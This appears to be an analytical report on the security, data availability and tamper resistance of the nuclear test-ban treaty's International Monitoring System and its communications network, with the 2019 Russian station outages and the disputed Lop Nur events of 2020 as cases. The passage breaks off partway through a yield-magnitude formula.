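An internet tunnel, or virtual private network (VPN), connects two computers privately over public lines. The computers agree on a secret key, and each encrypts what it sends and adds a check value. An internet company in between can see that they are communicating but cannot read the data or change them unnoticed. The satellite network has similar protection. It changed contractors in 2008, and CTBTO's *Migration of Global Communications Infrastructure complete* reported that the new version used encryption and authentication.

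The tunnel protects the data only until they reach its far end, where a computer decrypts them and whoever controls that computer can change them. Because both ends have the secret key, the tunnel, like any shared-key code, also cannot prove to a third party what the station sent. A station's signature stays with the data through every hub and archive, so the IDC could still check frames sent over an ordinary internet connection or posted to Vienna on a memory stick.

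| Problem | Encryption and closed access | Signature made at the station |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider changes readings on the satellite link | Prevent it | Reveals it |
| The operator of a national hub changes readings | No help | Reveals it |
| An outsider reads the data | Prevent it | No help |
| An outsider tries to log in to the station's computer | Make it harder | No help |
| Somebody jams the link or pulls out a plug | No help | No help |

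The login attempt is the best reason to have a private network. In 1997 the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's experts planned the GCI as a "closed user group", open only to approved users. The Secretariat and station operators increasingly use it to control stations remotely, so an intruder could control stations as well as read seismograms. However, station operators can connect from outside through VPNs, universities and private contractors get temporary access to station systems, and some third parties keep their own equipment at IMS sites. A password stolen from any of them might let an intruder in, so the stations still need to check the signature on every command.

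Keeping the readings secret matters much less, because so many people are allowed to see them. Every signatory state is entitled to them, 22 states have signed agreements to use them for tsunami warnings, and at the end of 2025 outside researchers held 28 contracts for free access, according to CTBTO. Encryption is more useful for passwords and for reports from on-site inspectors, who may have seen confidential things at a military site. The inspectors' portable equipment must connect them to Vienna within days of an inspection request.

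Encryption also revives an old worry for the host, which can read the signed frames before they enter the GCI equipment but not the encrypted signal that comes out. If the host suspects that the equipment contains a hidden sensor, it has to inspect the equipment, because monitoring the signal won't reveal one.

### How much capacity did the planners expect to need?

The 1997 experts worked out how much data the stations would send. Their seismic array had 15 channels, each with 40 readings a second of 24 bits, like the array in the earlier examples. They calculated its needs in four steps:

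1. The readings come to 15 × 40 × 24 = 14,400 bits a second, or 14.4 kilobits.
2. Compression halves this to 7.2 kilobits.
3. Transmission protocols and authentication add 20%, making about 8.6.
4. Spare capacity, or headroom, adds another 50%, making about 13.

Signatures of 40 bytes lengthen the compressed readings by about 7%, which would use roughly a third of the allowance in step 3. Signatures of 64 bytes lengthen them by about 11%, which would use more than half.

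The link's spare capacity lets a station catch up after an outage. If the spare capacity is half the normal flow, the station needs two hours to clear one hour's backlog. CTBTO wants the next network to give live data priority so that the backlog does not displace new data.

The experts did the same sum for the other types of station and added up the results.

| Type of station | Number | Kilobits a second per station, with headroom | Megabytes a day for all stations |
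|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic arrays | 29 | 13 | 3,883 |
| Other primary seismic stations | 21 | 3.4 | 742 |
| Hydrophone stations | 6 | 10 | 643 |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 0.9 | 556 |
| Hydroacoustic stations on land | 5 | 2.2 | 119 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Send on request | 198 |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Send once or twice a day | 48 |
| Total | 321 | | 6,189 |

The network would need capacity for about 6 gigabytes a day, including headroom, with the 29 arrays accounting for nearly two-thirds of that total. On a normal day, the stations would send about 4.2 gigabytes.

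Actual traffic soon exceeded the estimate. The network was carrying 8 gigabytes a day by May 2007, according to *The Global Communication Infrastructure of the International Monitoring System* (2007). In September 2008 CTBTO counted 9 gigabytes a day arriving in Vienna and 7 going out to member states, although the station network was not yet complete. According to its 2025 call to companies, about 32 gigabytes a day travel to the IDC, nearly eight times the 1997 figure without headroom, and even more goes out. CTBTO's annual report for the same year gives an average of only 36 gigabytes a day for all "data and products", so the figures in the two documents must cover different things.

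Some of the growth comes from better stations. The experts assumed that infrasound stations would have the minimum specification of four sensors with ten readings a second, but many exceed it.

Even so, the amounts are small by today's standards. Spread over a day, 32 gigabytes is about 3 megabits a second, enough to stream one high-definition film, and each of the IDC's internet connections can handle over 3,000 times as much. It is harder to keep the data flowing steadily from hundreds of remote places, some of which have unreliable electricity.

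### Who has run the network?

CTBTO hires one company at a time to run the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI), normally for ten years. The first satellite dishes were installed in 1998, at the Vienna headquarters and at the seismic station in Sonseca, Spain. By 2007 the network had 210 circuits through six satellites, as well as leased lines and internet tunnels.

The second contractor, Psi-Sys, took over in 2008. The new network used different satellites, so technicians spent ten months turning the dishes and installing new equipment at more than 210 places, including northern Greenland and Rarotonga in the South Pacific.

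CTBTO's licence application names the American company Hughes Network Systems as the third contractor. In May 2017, Hughes (2017) announced a contract to connect more than 300 remote monitoring sites for a "global multinational organization", which was almost certainly CTBTO. The main links would use satellites or private land lines, with mobile phone networks, internet tunnels and a portable satellite service as backup. Each new contractor has promised that the links will work 99.5% of the time.

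The third contract ends on 30 June 2028, and the fourth contractor must have moved every site by then. CTBTO asked companies about their technology and prices in May 2025 and later hired a project manager. It expected to finish the technical requirements in the first quarter of 2026 and invite bids shortly afterwards, but in June 2026 its procurement page, *Global Communications Infrastructure IV*, still listed only the 2025 call. At the 2008 pace, moving 273 sites would take 13 months, so the new contractor would have to start by about June 2027.

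### Low-orbit satellites and new threats

CTBTO wants the fourth network to use satellites in low Earth orbit, such as SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Araujo, in *Next Generations of the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI)*, suggests using them as the main link at selected sites, with a geostationary satellite as backup. Low-orbit satellites offer more bandwidth and much shorter delays than geostationary ones, with smaller equipment, and they could reach polar stations directly. Araujo cautions that each link needs its own analysis and that a country's telecommunications rules may not allow the equipment.

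Two satellite systems with different owners would be harder to jam or switch off than one, but they would not protect a station against a power cut or a host country that refused to license either system.

Mfondoum and colleagues think the main threats to the next network are cyberattacks that use AI or quantum computers, export restrictions that could delay equipment, and inflation or budget cuts that could make the contract unaffordable. They consider balancing cost, availability and security the central problem.

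They propose post-quantum encryption of the links to guard against quantum computers. This would use little extra capacity, because the two ends need the new algorithms mainly when they set up a connection. It would keep future intruders out of the tunnels but would not protect the stations' signatures. If an array signed every channel with ML-DSA, the signatures alone would need more than twice the capacity that the 1997 experts allowed for the whole station. CTBTO now plans for 2 to 150 kilobits a second from each sender, so it should choose the future signature scheme before it fixes the capacity of the links.

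The draft requirements also give the contractor 60 days to fix a critical security flaw. That is too long for a network used to control monitoring stations, because attackers often exploit a flaw within days of its publication.

The contractor does not need to handle the signing keys, because CTBTO is buying the new public key infrastructure separately. It would be sensible to give the two contracts to different companies. A firm that carries signed data can lose or delay them, and might be able to forge them if it also helped to run the certificate authority.

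### Checking a station without trusting Vienna

If a dishonest official in Vienna removed the signal of an explosion from a recording before passing it on, an NDC that checked the station's signature would find that it no longer matched the data. The official could not make a valid new signature without the station's private key. If the IDC forwarded only a bulletin, or readings that it had signed itself, the NDC would have no station signature to check.

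Governments cannot check all the data they receive in this way. NDCs can get CD-1.1 frames with the signatures attached, but they can also fetch recordings through SeedLink, a standard service among seismologists. SeedLink's usual format leaves the signatures out. The amount NDCs fetched through it tripled from an average of 600 gigabytes a month in 2024 to 1.8 terabytes by the end of 2025. SeedLink is convenient for everyday analysis, but a government that wanted to dispute a recording would need the original signed frames.

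Capacity also limits how much data a state can check. The 1997 experts proposed sending each state up to 100 megabytes a day free, with states paying for anything more. The free allowance would have covered half an hour of raw data from all 29 arrays, so a government using it alone could have checked only about 2% of a normal day's data. CTBTO now expects an NDC to receive between 20 and 650 kilobits a second. The upper figure is 7 gigabytes a day, about a fifth of what arrives in Vienna, so an NDC that relied on its GCI link would still have to choose which stations to follow.

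A government also needs computers and trained staff to make the checks. CTBTO provides GCI links to 70 NDCs, and others connect through internet-based services. Seventeen states have set up or revived an NDC since 2022 under a CTBTO programme that offers training and equipment. States without an NDC rely on CTBTO in Vienna or on friendly governments.

Even a well-equipped NDC has to trust Vienna for the stations' certificates. But if it kept a copy of each certificate, it would notice an unexpected change of key and could ask about it.

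A signature also cannot reveal data that the IDC never forwarded. The NDC would see a gap but could not tell from it whether the station, the network or somebody in Vienna was responsible. It could ask the host state for its copy of the missing frames and check their signatures. If the signatures were valid and the station's records showed that it had sent the frames on time, suspicion would fall on the network or somebody in Vienna.

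### What if the International Data Centre fails?

In 1996, Draelos warned that the IDC might be a *single point of failure*, a part whose loss would stop the whole system. Every station was to send its data to the IDC, and every government was to get the data from it. A fire, a cyberattack or a political dispute with the host country, Austria, could have cut off data to every government even while the stations kept recording and signing it.

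Draelos recommended that NDCs provide a backup for storing and routing the data. The NDCs could also produce the lists of events, as long as the data kept their integrity. Signatures make this plan workable among rival states. If a fire destroyed the archive in Vienna, the IDC could rebuild it from copies in Washington, Moscow and Beijing, and check the stations' signatures to confirm that none of the three had altered the data. A government could leave out frames that embarrassed it, but the other copies would probably include them.

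The bulletins are harder to protect in this way, because they contain the judgement of the IDC's analysts as well as measurements. Draelos wanted at least two people to take part in producing each bulletin.

CTBTO has since duplicated the IDC's computer network, which protects against a broken machine or cable but not against the loss of the building. It therefore wants the fourth GCI to include a disaster recovery site. Every station, laboratory and NDC would connect to this site, and CTBTO could redirect all the traffic there if it lost the IDC. It has not yet announced how quickly the switch must happen. CTBTO also wants to be able to move the site at short notice, so the contractor must design equipment that can be set up again elsewhere.

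A disaster recovery site run by the same organisation would share staff, software and a certificate authority with the first site. An intruder who had broken into the first might get into the second with the same stolen password, and a dispute that paralysed the Secretariat would affect both. Complete copies of the signed data at several NDCs, in countries that do not trust one another, would protect better against these dangers. The disaster recovery site would restore service faster, because the stations would already be connected to it.

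## How much data must arrive, and what happens when a station goes silent?

A host state can withhold a signed recording even if it cannot forge one, so data availability is a security requirement as well as an engineering one. An agreed minimum for availability cannot force a station to transmit, but it helps other governments tell an unusual gap in the data from a normal one.

### The minimum requirements

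In 1997 the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's experts specified how much of each station's data must arrive over a year. The table converts their percentages into hours and adds the 99.5% target for the contractor that runs the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI).

| Part of the network | Minimum availability | Loss this allows in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations | 98% | 175 hours |
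| The same stations, counting only data that arrive on time | 97% | 263 hours |
| Radionuclide stations | 95% | 438 hours |
| Existing auxiliary seismic stations | 90% | 876 hours |
| GCI | 99.5% | 44 hours |

Data from seismic and hydroacoustic stations must reach the IDC within five minutes, which is presumably what "on time" means. Waveform stations must also be able to store at least seven days of data, on site or at an NDC, so they can send it after an outage. A radionuclide station may be down for at most seven days in a row and 15 days a year. The experts called 95% a goal for noble gas equipment. New and upgraded auxiliary stations must meet the same standard as primary ones.

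These numbers appear to have stayed the same. CTBTO's *Fifth workshop on ims operation and maintenance, 3 to 9 october 2015* gives the same range of 95% to 98% for stations, and in 2025 CTBTO still measured the GCI contractor against 99.5%.

The percentages are annual averages, so they limit how much data a station can lose but not when it can lose it. A host that switched off a primary seismic station for three hours on the day of a test would lower its annual availability by only 0.03 percentage points. It could do this 58 times a year and still meet the 98% minimum. At a radionuclide station, the seven days of permitted silence may be long enough for a cloud of debris to pass undetected.

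Timing matters because the network's sensitivity changes from hour to hour. In *Tracking of fine scale infrasound IMS network performances in near real time*, Vergoz, Le Pichon and colleagues (2025) calculated the smallest explosion that at least three infrasound stations could detect. Between 2021 and 2025, this minimum ranged from 100 to 2,000 tonnes of TNT. It was highest when poor sound transmission through the atmosphere, noise at the stations and station outages coincided. A host that followed the weather could time an outage for when its station mattered most.

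### What counts as available data?

If someone disconnects a seismometer, the digitiser may go on producing validly signed frames that contain only identical, useless readings. Since 2013, the calculation has left out waveform data if the sensor provides no input or the signal never changes, according to *Operation of International Monitoring System Network* (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015). The rule for radionuclide data is stricter, because a measurement counts only after the IDC's analysts have reviewed and categorised it.

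Arrays need a further rule, since some of their sensors may fail while others keep working. Under the 1997 specifications, a seismic array is "mission capable" if at least 80% of its sensors work, and an infrasound array if at least three do. An array of ten seismometers can lose two and still qualify. Averaging the signals from several sensors reduces random noise by a factor of roughly the square root of their number, so losing two would raise the noise by about 12% (√(10/8) ≈ 1.12). Losing one sensor from a four-sensor infrasound array would raise it by about 15%. A host could use this tolerance to make a station slightly less sensitive without breaking any rule.

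Vergoz and colleagues set an infrasound station's availability to zero only when fewer than two sensors work. A station with exactly two working sensors would therefore count as available in their study but would not be mission capable under the 1997 rule.

*State of Health Monitoring of the IMS Network* (Han, Campus and colleagues) describes a Secretariat tool that reports authenticated and unauthenticated data availability separately, along with timeliness, mission capability and gaps. Separate availability figures let staff spot a station that transmits all its data but has stopped signing them. CTBTO does not specify which figure it uses for its published averages. It should publish the authenticated one, because a government cannot rely on unsigned data in a dispute.

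### How much arrives in practice?

The table compares the minimums with the 2014 averages from Nikolova and colleagues and the 2024 averages from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

| Type of station | Minimum | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 98% | 95.7% | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 90% | 86.1% | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 98% | 88.8% | 84.5% |
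| Infrasound | 98% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide particles | 95% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Radionuclide noble gases | 95% | 75.1% | 87.3% |

The CTBTO calls data availability in 2024 high, but only the particle stations met their minimum. Infrasound stations came close, and Vergoz and colleagues put their availability above 98% in 2025. Since 2014, availability has improved greatly at the radionuclide stations but become much worse at the primary seismic stations, which lost an average of about 1,070 hours of data each in 2024, six times the allowance.

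An average does not show whether every station had some trouble or a few had a great deal. If 40 of the 45 certified primary stations had achieved 98.8% and the other five had sent nothing all year, the average would also have been 87.8%. A government worried about a particular host needs the figures for that host's stations. In 2020, member states were receiving a weekly summary of the network's condition and data availability (CTBTO, 2022).

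Most outages probably have innocent causes. Lightning often disables stations, some sites have no reliable mains electricity, and much of the equipment is old. In 2025 the Secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to, according to CTBTO, in countries including Canada, Japan, Kiribati, Portugal and Russia. Replacement parts can spend a long time in customs, especially where the host has no agreement with the Commission that exempts them from duty. Hosts of auxiliary seismic stations must also pay for maintenance, which some developing countries struggle to afford. The cable at Diego Garcia, which still needed repair at the end of 2025, probably explains part of the hydroacoustic shortfall.

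A working satellite link does not guarantee that data will arrive. *Station and NDC Infrastructure Resilience Optimisation* (Kennedy, Guenther and colleagues, 2021) reports many cases in which a station stopped sending although its link was up, then sent the missing data later. Something between the sensors and the link must have failed temporarily. Likely causes include the operator's firewalls and other network equipment, which the Secretariat may know little about. A host can therefore truthfully blame "network problems" even when the satellite link is up.

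The GCI's availability figures can hide a security problem when they leave out stations with long outages. In 2025 availability was 96.6%, equivalent to 298 lost hours. CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations, and without those sites the figure rises to 99.60%. The CTBTO (2022) report for 2019 makes a similar adjustment, from 98.32% to 99.93%. The adjusted figure is fair for judging a contractor, who cannot repair a host's power supply. But a host that wanted to silence its station might well do so by cutting the power, so other governments should look at the unadjusted figure.

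### Storing data and sending them later

The seven-day store can turn a loss into a mere delay, but it gives less protection than it seems to. On a link with the spare capacity that the experts planned in 1997, a station needs two days to clear one day's backlog. Suppose an outage lasts three days, and the station then sends the newest stored data first and overwrites anything more than seven days old:

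1. After four days back online, the station has sent two of the three missing days.
2. The oldest missing data are now seven days old, so the station starts to overwrite them.
3. Overwriting proceeds twice as fast as transmission, so the station loses 16 of the remaining 24 hours.

A station could avoid this by deleting only data that the IDC has acknowledged, or by using a bigger disk. The 15-channel array in the earlier examples produces about 78 megabytes of compressed readings a day, so a year of data would take up about 28 gigabytes, less than a cheap memory card holds. Seven days may have been a sensible minimum in 1997, but there is little reason to keep it so low now.

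### The Russian outages of August 2019

On the morning of 8 August 2019, there was an explosion at a Russian weapons test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. In Severodvinsk, 25 kilometres away, radiation briefly rose from its normal level of about 0.11 microsieverts an hour to 2. Two days later Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said that five of its employees had died in an accident involving "isotopic power sources". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

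Also on 10 August, CTBTO announced that four of its stations, one seismic and three infrasound, had detected an event that coincided with the explosion. The explosion was not a nuclear test, so the treaty would not have forbidden it. But radioactive particles from the accident could have revealed what kind of power source had exploded, and Russia's radionuclide stations were well placed to collect them.

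Several of these stations then stopped transmitting. Press reports disagreed on whether there were four or five. According to the fullest count, in Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019), only two of the seven stations Russia had contributed were sending data on 13 August, and two more had resumed by 20 August.

Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any particles. The table lists its results, as summarised in the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, alongside the reported outages.

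| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of particles | Position on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August, 12:00 UTC | Apparently still silent |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August, 12:00 UTC | Apparently still silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August, 18:00 UTC | Apparently still silent |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15 to 18 August | Sending again |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not given | Sending again |

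Zerbo and *The Wall Street Journal* made the outages public on 18 August. The next day a CTBTO spokeswoman said that Russian officials had reported "communication and network issues" at Dubna and Kirov, according to The Independent. On 20 August, Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and were "currently backfilling data", meaning sending the data they had stored. TASS reported that he praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation". RFE/RL noted that CTBTO did not comment that day on Dubna and Kirov. It is unclear from that month's press reports whether these two stations or Zalesovo ever supplied their missing data.

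Russia responded differently on the same day. The Kremlin said that there was no cause for alarm, but Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, disputed CTBTO's right to complain. He argued that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that CTBTO's mandate did not extend to weapons development, which he would not have needed to argue if the only problem had been a faulty connection.

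### Accident or deliberate silence?

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated the odds that the outages were a coincidence. He found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently go silent within days of one another, and even less likely so soon after a radiological accident nearby (Pollack 2019, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*).

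Such a result depends heavily on its assumptions. If each of seven stations is silent 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least five are silent on a given day is about 1 in 166,000. But particle stations worldwide were missing 17% of their data in 2014, and at that rate the chance rises to about 1 in 450. It would still be a remarkable coincidence for the outages to begin in the same week as the explosion.

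The more serious objection is that the failures may not have been independent. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) reports that Russia's Defence Ministry runs the stations. They may therefore share network equipment, so one fault could silence several. Peleduy's silence may also have an innocent explanation, since the station received new equipment and passed a new technical check at some point in 2019.

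A shared fault does not explain the timing well, though. It would probably have stopped the stations together, but they failed at least three days apart. The three stations for which the simulation gives a definite particle arrival time went silent at about that time. Deliberate silence is the more likely explanation for Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, but nobody has proved it.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's engine. Pollack suggests Russia may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home. But Russia's own weather service soon published a list of radioactive substances it had found in Severodvinsk on the day of the accident. The list included barium-140 and strontium-91, which showed that nuclear fission had taken place.

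Jeffrey Lewis, also of the Middlebury Institute, argued in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. His argument holds for the explosion, which four stations detected, but less well for the particles. In Zerbo's simulation, they reached no station outside Russia until 18 August, when they arrived at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. By then, ten days after the explosion, practically no strontium-91 would have been left, because its half-life is less than ten hours. About 58% of the barium-140 would have remained, but the wind would have spread it thinly. A host that silences its stations can therefore destroy some of the evidence, even if it cannot hide the event.

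### What can late data settle?

If a station later delivers all its missing data with valid signatures, this supports the claim that only the connection failed. A network fault does not stop a radionuclide station's air pump or detector, so the station should still have complete measurements for the missing days, along with the usual records of airflow and door openings. It should also have the filters, which a laboratory in another country can remeasure. If the station has no measurements for those days, something other than the connection must have failed, and the host needs a different explanation.

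Late data cannot show why the transmission stopped. An operator could unplug the link, study the measurements for a week and then send them if they were harmless. The backlog would be complete and genuine, but the host would have had the chance to withhold it. If several stations went silent in this way whenever something sensitive happened nearby, the pattern would be stronger evidence of deliberate interruption than any single outage.

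A signature also does not prove when it was made, because the time stamp comes from the station's own clock. The host has almost no time to prepare a false frame if data reach Vienna within five minutes, but a ten-day delay gives it time to construct a recording, set the clock back and feed the false readings to the authenticator. Late data therefore deserve less trust, even when their signatures are valid. The requirement for timely data helps prevent forgery as well as being convenient for analysts.

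An honest operator could easily limit this doubt. At the end of each day without a connection, the station could hash all its signed data into one 32-byte number, and the operator could read it to Vienna over the telephone as 64 letters and digits. When the data finally arrived, the IDC could check that they gave the same hash. If they did, the operator would have had at most a day to alter them before calling, or an hour if the calls were hourly. A dishonest operator might refuse to call, but that would be suspicious, because a network fault at the station rarely disables every telephone in the area.

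### What must a host do, and what if it refuses?

Once the treaty is in force, a host will have a clear legal duty to transmit data. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* requires "uninterrupted data" from primary seismic stations and requires data from auxiliary stations to be immediately available when the IDC requests them. But these duties have not yet taken effect, so Ryabkov was largely right that the treaty itself did not oblige Russia to send anything.

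Hosts and operators can accept duties in other ways, most obviously by signing contracts, so "strictly voluntary for any country" goes too far. In 2025 the Commission had contracts covering 170 certified stations and noble gas systems. In 2019 it spent $19.6 million on such contracts for 181 facilities, an average of about $108,000 each. Operators under contract send monthly reports, and the Secretariat compares their work with an agreed maintenance plan. According to Han and colleagues, an operator's responsibilities include repairing unexpected faults promptly and reporting any unauthorised access to the station.

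The Commission also has agreements with some host governments, but these deal mostly with practical matters such as maintenance, taxes and customs. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires a state that has signed or ratified a treaty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect. A state that permanently shut down all its stations might break this rule, but it would be hard to argue that ten days of missing data did.

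The Secretariat has few ways to enforce any of these duties. It could stop paying an operator, but the station would then probably send even less data. It could publicly accuse the host country, but it needs that country's cooperation to get the station running again. This may explain why Zerbo thanked the Russian operators and did not publicly ask why five stations had failed. Even the limited information CTBTO released in 2019 led Russia to accuse it of meddling.

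Other governments can speak more freely. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, Israel complained in 2025 that some stations in the Middle East were not providing data.

After the treaty enters into force, governments would have stronger options. If a station's silence raised concern about a possible test, one party could ask another for clarification, and the other would have to answer within 48 hours. If the host country ignored requests to fix the problem, the conference of the parties could suspend its rights under the treaty. In serious cases, the conference could recommend collective measures or refer the matter to the United Nations.

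None of these penalties is automatic, whereas a member that falls two years behind with its contributions loses its vote without anyone having to prove bad intent. The parties could adopt a similarly simple rule for missing data, such as requiring any radionuclide station that goes silent for more than two days to send all the filters from that period to a laboratory chosen by the Secretariat. This would cost an operator with a broken router little more than the postage, but a host with something to hide would have to explain why the filters were missing.

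## Which kinds of tampering would a valid signature fail to reveal?

A valid signature can reveal only tampering that happens after the data are signed. The authenticator signs whatever numbers reach it, whether or not they match the real ground motion, so a station can deliver every frame on time with valid signatures and still mislead the governments that rely on it.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories knew before the treaty was finished that the network had to withstand more than forgery. In *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats* (February 1996), Craft proposed a set of system-level threats for the designers to plan against and identified who might carry them out. Craft doubted that people agreed on the network's security requirements and noted that nobody had clearly stated which threats it had to resist. Six months later, Draelos was still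 calling for agreement on a *threat model*, which describes the possible attackers and what they can do, and a *trust model*, which sets out whom each user has to rely on.

Signatures, certificates and signed commands now counter most threats to data in transit from the stations. The physical protection of the sensors is weaker. An array's sensors may be spread over several kilometres of open country, in the state that other governments suspect.

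### False signals, noise and misused keys

A host could create a false signal for a sensor to measure. The sensor would record it accurately, but the signal would come from somebody in the vault rather than an event a thousand kilometres away.

Arrays make it harder to fake a signal by disturbing a sensor, which a valid signature would not reveal. Under the 1997 specifications of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission, an infrasound station has at least four sensors, three at the corners of a triangle with sides of one to three kilometres and one at the centre. Sound takes nearly nine seconds to travel three kilometres, so a real signal reaches the sensors at different times, and the delays show which direction it came from. A disturbance at one sensor appears in only one channel. The 21 primary seismic stations planned without arrays lack this check.

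The Commission's experts also warned that stations can be "locally blinded" if somebody raises the background level around them. The readings would be true and the signatures valid, but the noise would bury the signal. Traffic, pumps or a quarry could have the same effect innocently. The strength of a seismic signal grows roughly as the explosion's yield to the power of 0.75, so if the noise doubles, the smallest explosion a station can pick out grows by a factor of

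2^(1/0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A station that could previously detect 100 tonnes would then need about 250.

Someone might also tamper with the data between the sensor and the authenticator, before the data are signed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency face this problem with the instruments they leave running unattended at nuclear sites. Idaho National Laboratory calls detecting tampering between a detector and its electronics one of the agency's long-standing challenges, and has investigated whether noise in the system could reveal such tampering.

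Anyone who could use the private key outside the authenticator could sign an invented recording. If the real authenticator were still sending, the IDC would have two different recordings of the same ten seconds, both validly signed, and would know something was wrong. If only the false recording arrived, checking the signature would not reveal the forgery.

The forger would still have to invent a believable recording, and distant earthquakes make that difficult. Earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more happen about four times a day worldwide, and sensitive stations record many of them from thousands of kilometres away. A whole day of fake quiet would lack signals that neighbouring stations had recorded. Ten minutes would be much safer, because the chance of such an earthquake in any given ten minutes is only about 3%.

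### Locked vaults and keys that erase themselves

The 1997 requirements call for tamper-protected housings around digitisers and authenticators, and for active tamper detectors on boreholes, enclosures and vaults. Every alarm must go to the IDC. According to Sandia National Laboratories in 2014, the equipment sits together in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch. A waveform station reports the switch's state in its data stream, a radionuclide station sends a message when the state changes, and the IDC monitors both.

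An intruder cannot delete the alarm from a frame that the station has already signed. But if somebody defeats the door switch, the authenticator will sign a report that the door is shut even if it is open, just as it would sign false data from a compromised sensor.

Real alarms also need interpreting, because technicians often open doors for good reasons. An alarm is useful only if someone in Vienna checks it against the maintenance plan and asks the operator about any unscheduled visit.

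Hydrophones are an exception, because they digitise their readings underwater. The 1997 specifications require hydrophone stations to report on the hydrophone, clock, calibration and data link. Unlike seismic stations, they do not have to report on an enclosure. The depth of the water provides some protection instead.

A stronger kind of enclosure destroys the private key when it detects tampering. Brotz lists this among the principles of a Sandia monitoring device for arms control. An intruder who opens such an enclosure cannot close it and resume signing, because the key is gone and any new key needs a new certificate. If the detector works, the intrusion therefore causes an obvious interruption in the signed data.

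If a remote station erases its key whenever a tamper alarm goes off, a false alarm caused by lightning, a failed battery or a clumsy technician would stop it from signing until it had a new key and certificate. That might take weeks if witnesses had to travel there. A host could also set off the alarm deliberately and blame the weather. Key erasure makes more sense for the authenticator's own box, which technicians rarely need to open, than for a vault they visit regularly. Using it in either place would not stop someone from disturbing the ground outside.

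### Checking one station against the others

Sandia calls the network's approach "two-factor" because it combines protection of the data with geophysical analysis. Analysts watch each station's background for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. Under the 1997 requirements, the IDC should check for each event whether every station with a high probability of detecting it did so. It should also examine detections that only one station reports.

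Suppose several foreign stations record an explosion of a size that a station in the host state should detect with a probability of 0.99. The host station's data arrive on time with valid signatures but show no event. An honest, working station would miss the event 1% of the time, while a station with a dead sensor, or one tampered with to hide the event, would miss it every time. The missing detection is therefore 100 times (1 ÷ 0.01) as likely if the station is faulty in this way or has been tampered with as it is if the station is honest and working.

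This ratio is an upper limit. It falls to 50 to 1 if the fault or tampering would hide only half of such events. It also falls quickly if a working station would be less likely to detect the event.

| Probability that a working station detects the event | Chance of an ordinary miss | Silence favours a fault or tampering by up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 2.5 to 1 |
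| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

A ratio of 100 to 1 means that the silence should multiply the analyst's odds of tampering or a fault by 100, so the resulting probability depends on the analyst's earlier estimate. If that estimate was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the station was sending false or useless data, the silence would raise it to about 9%, not 99%. With a detection probability of 0.6, it would rise only to 0.25%. The calculation also doesn't show whether the cause is a broken sensor or a dishonest host. To determine that, the Secretariat needs the door records, the maintenance history and perhaps a visit.

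Misses are also common in a large network. If 20 stations each have a 99% chance of detecting an event, at least one will miss it 18% of the time. A single miss therefore justifies a technical check, not an accusation. It would be much more suspicious if a station regularly recorded foreign explosions of a certain size but missed similar ones in its own country.

A host can weaken this evidence by making the station noisier. If the extra noise lowers the detection probability from 0.99 to 0.6, the silence is easy to explain as an ordinary miss. Comparing stations therefore requires monitoring their background noise. A sudden rise in noise shortly before an event deserves attention even if the station otherwise appears healthy.

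The same reasoning applies to a faked signal. Suppose one station reports an explosion, and three others would each have a 90% chance of detecting it if it were real. All three would miss a real explosion only once in 1,000 times, so if none of them detects anything, that is strong evidence against the report. But if the reported explosion is so small that each has only a 10% chance of detecting it, all three would miss it 73% of the time, so the lack of detections is almost no evidence against the report.

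Tampering is hardest to detect when it involves small events near a single station. Comparing the station's data with data from other stations works very well for large explosions but fails near the detection threshold, where the temptation to cheat is greatest.

### The disputed events of June 2020

Governments are already arguing about a case of this kind, although nobody has alleged that the data are false. In early 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) responded that the network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, both far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which it can identify a nuclear test.

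The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports that another US official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude of 2.75 recorded by a single station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. Yeaw saw very little possibility that this was anything other than one explosion, and said the data did not fit mining blasts. That is hard to reconcile with the CTBTO's account, which describes two events. The published coordinates of those events are about 60 kilometres apart, although locations based on such weak signals may be quite inaccurate.

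A common formula for explosions in hard rock gives an idea of the size:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes).

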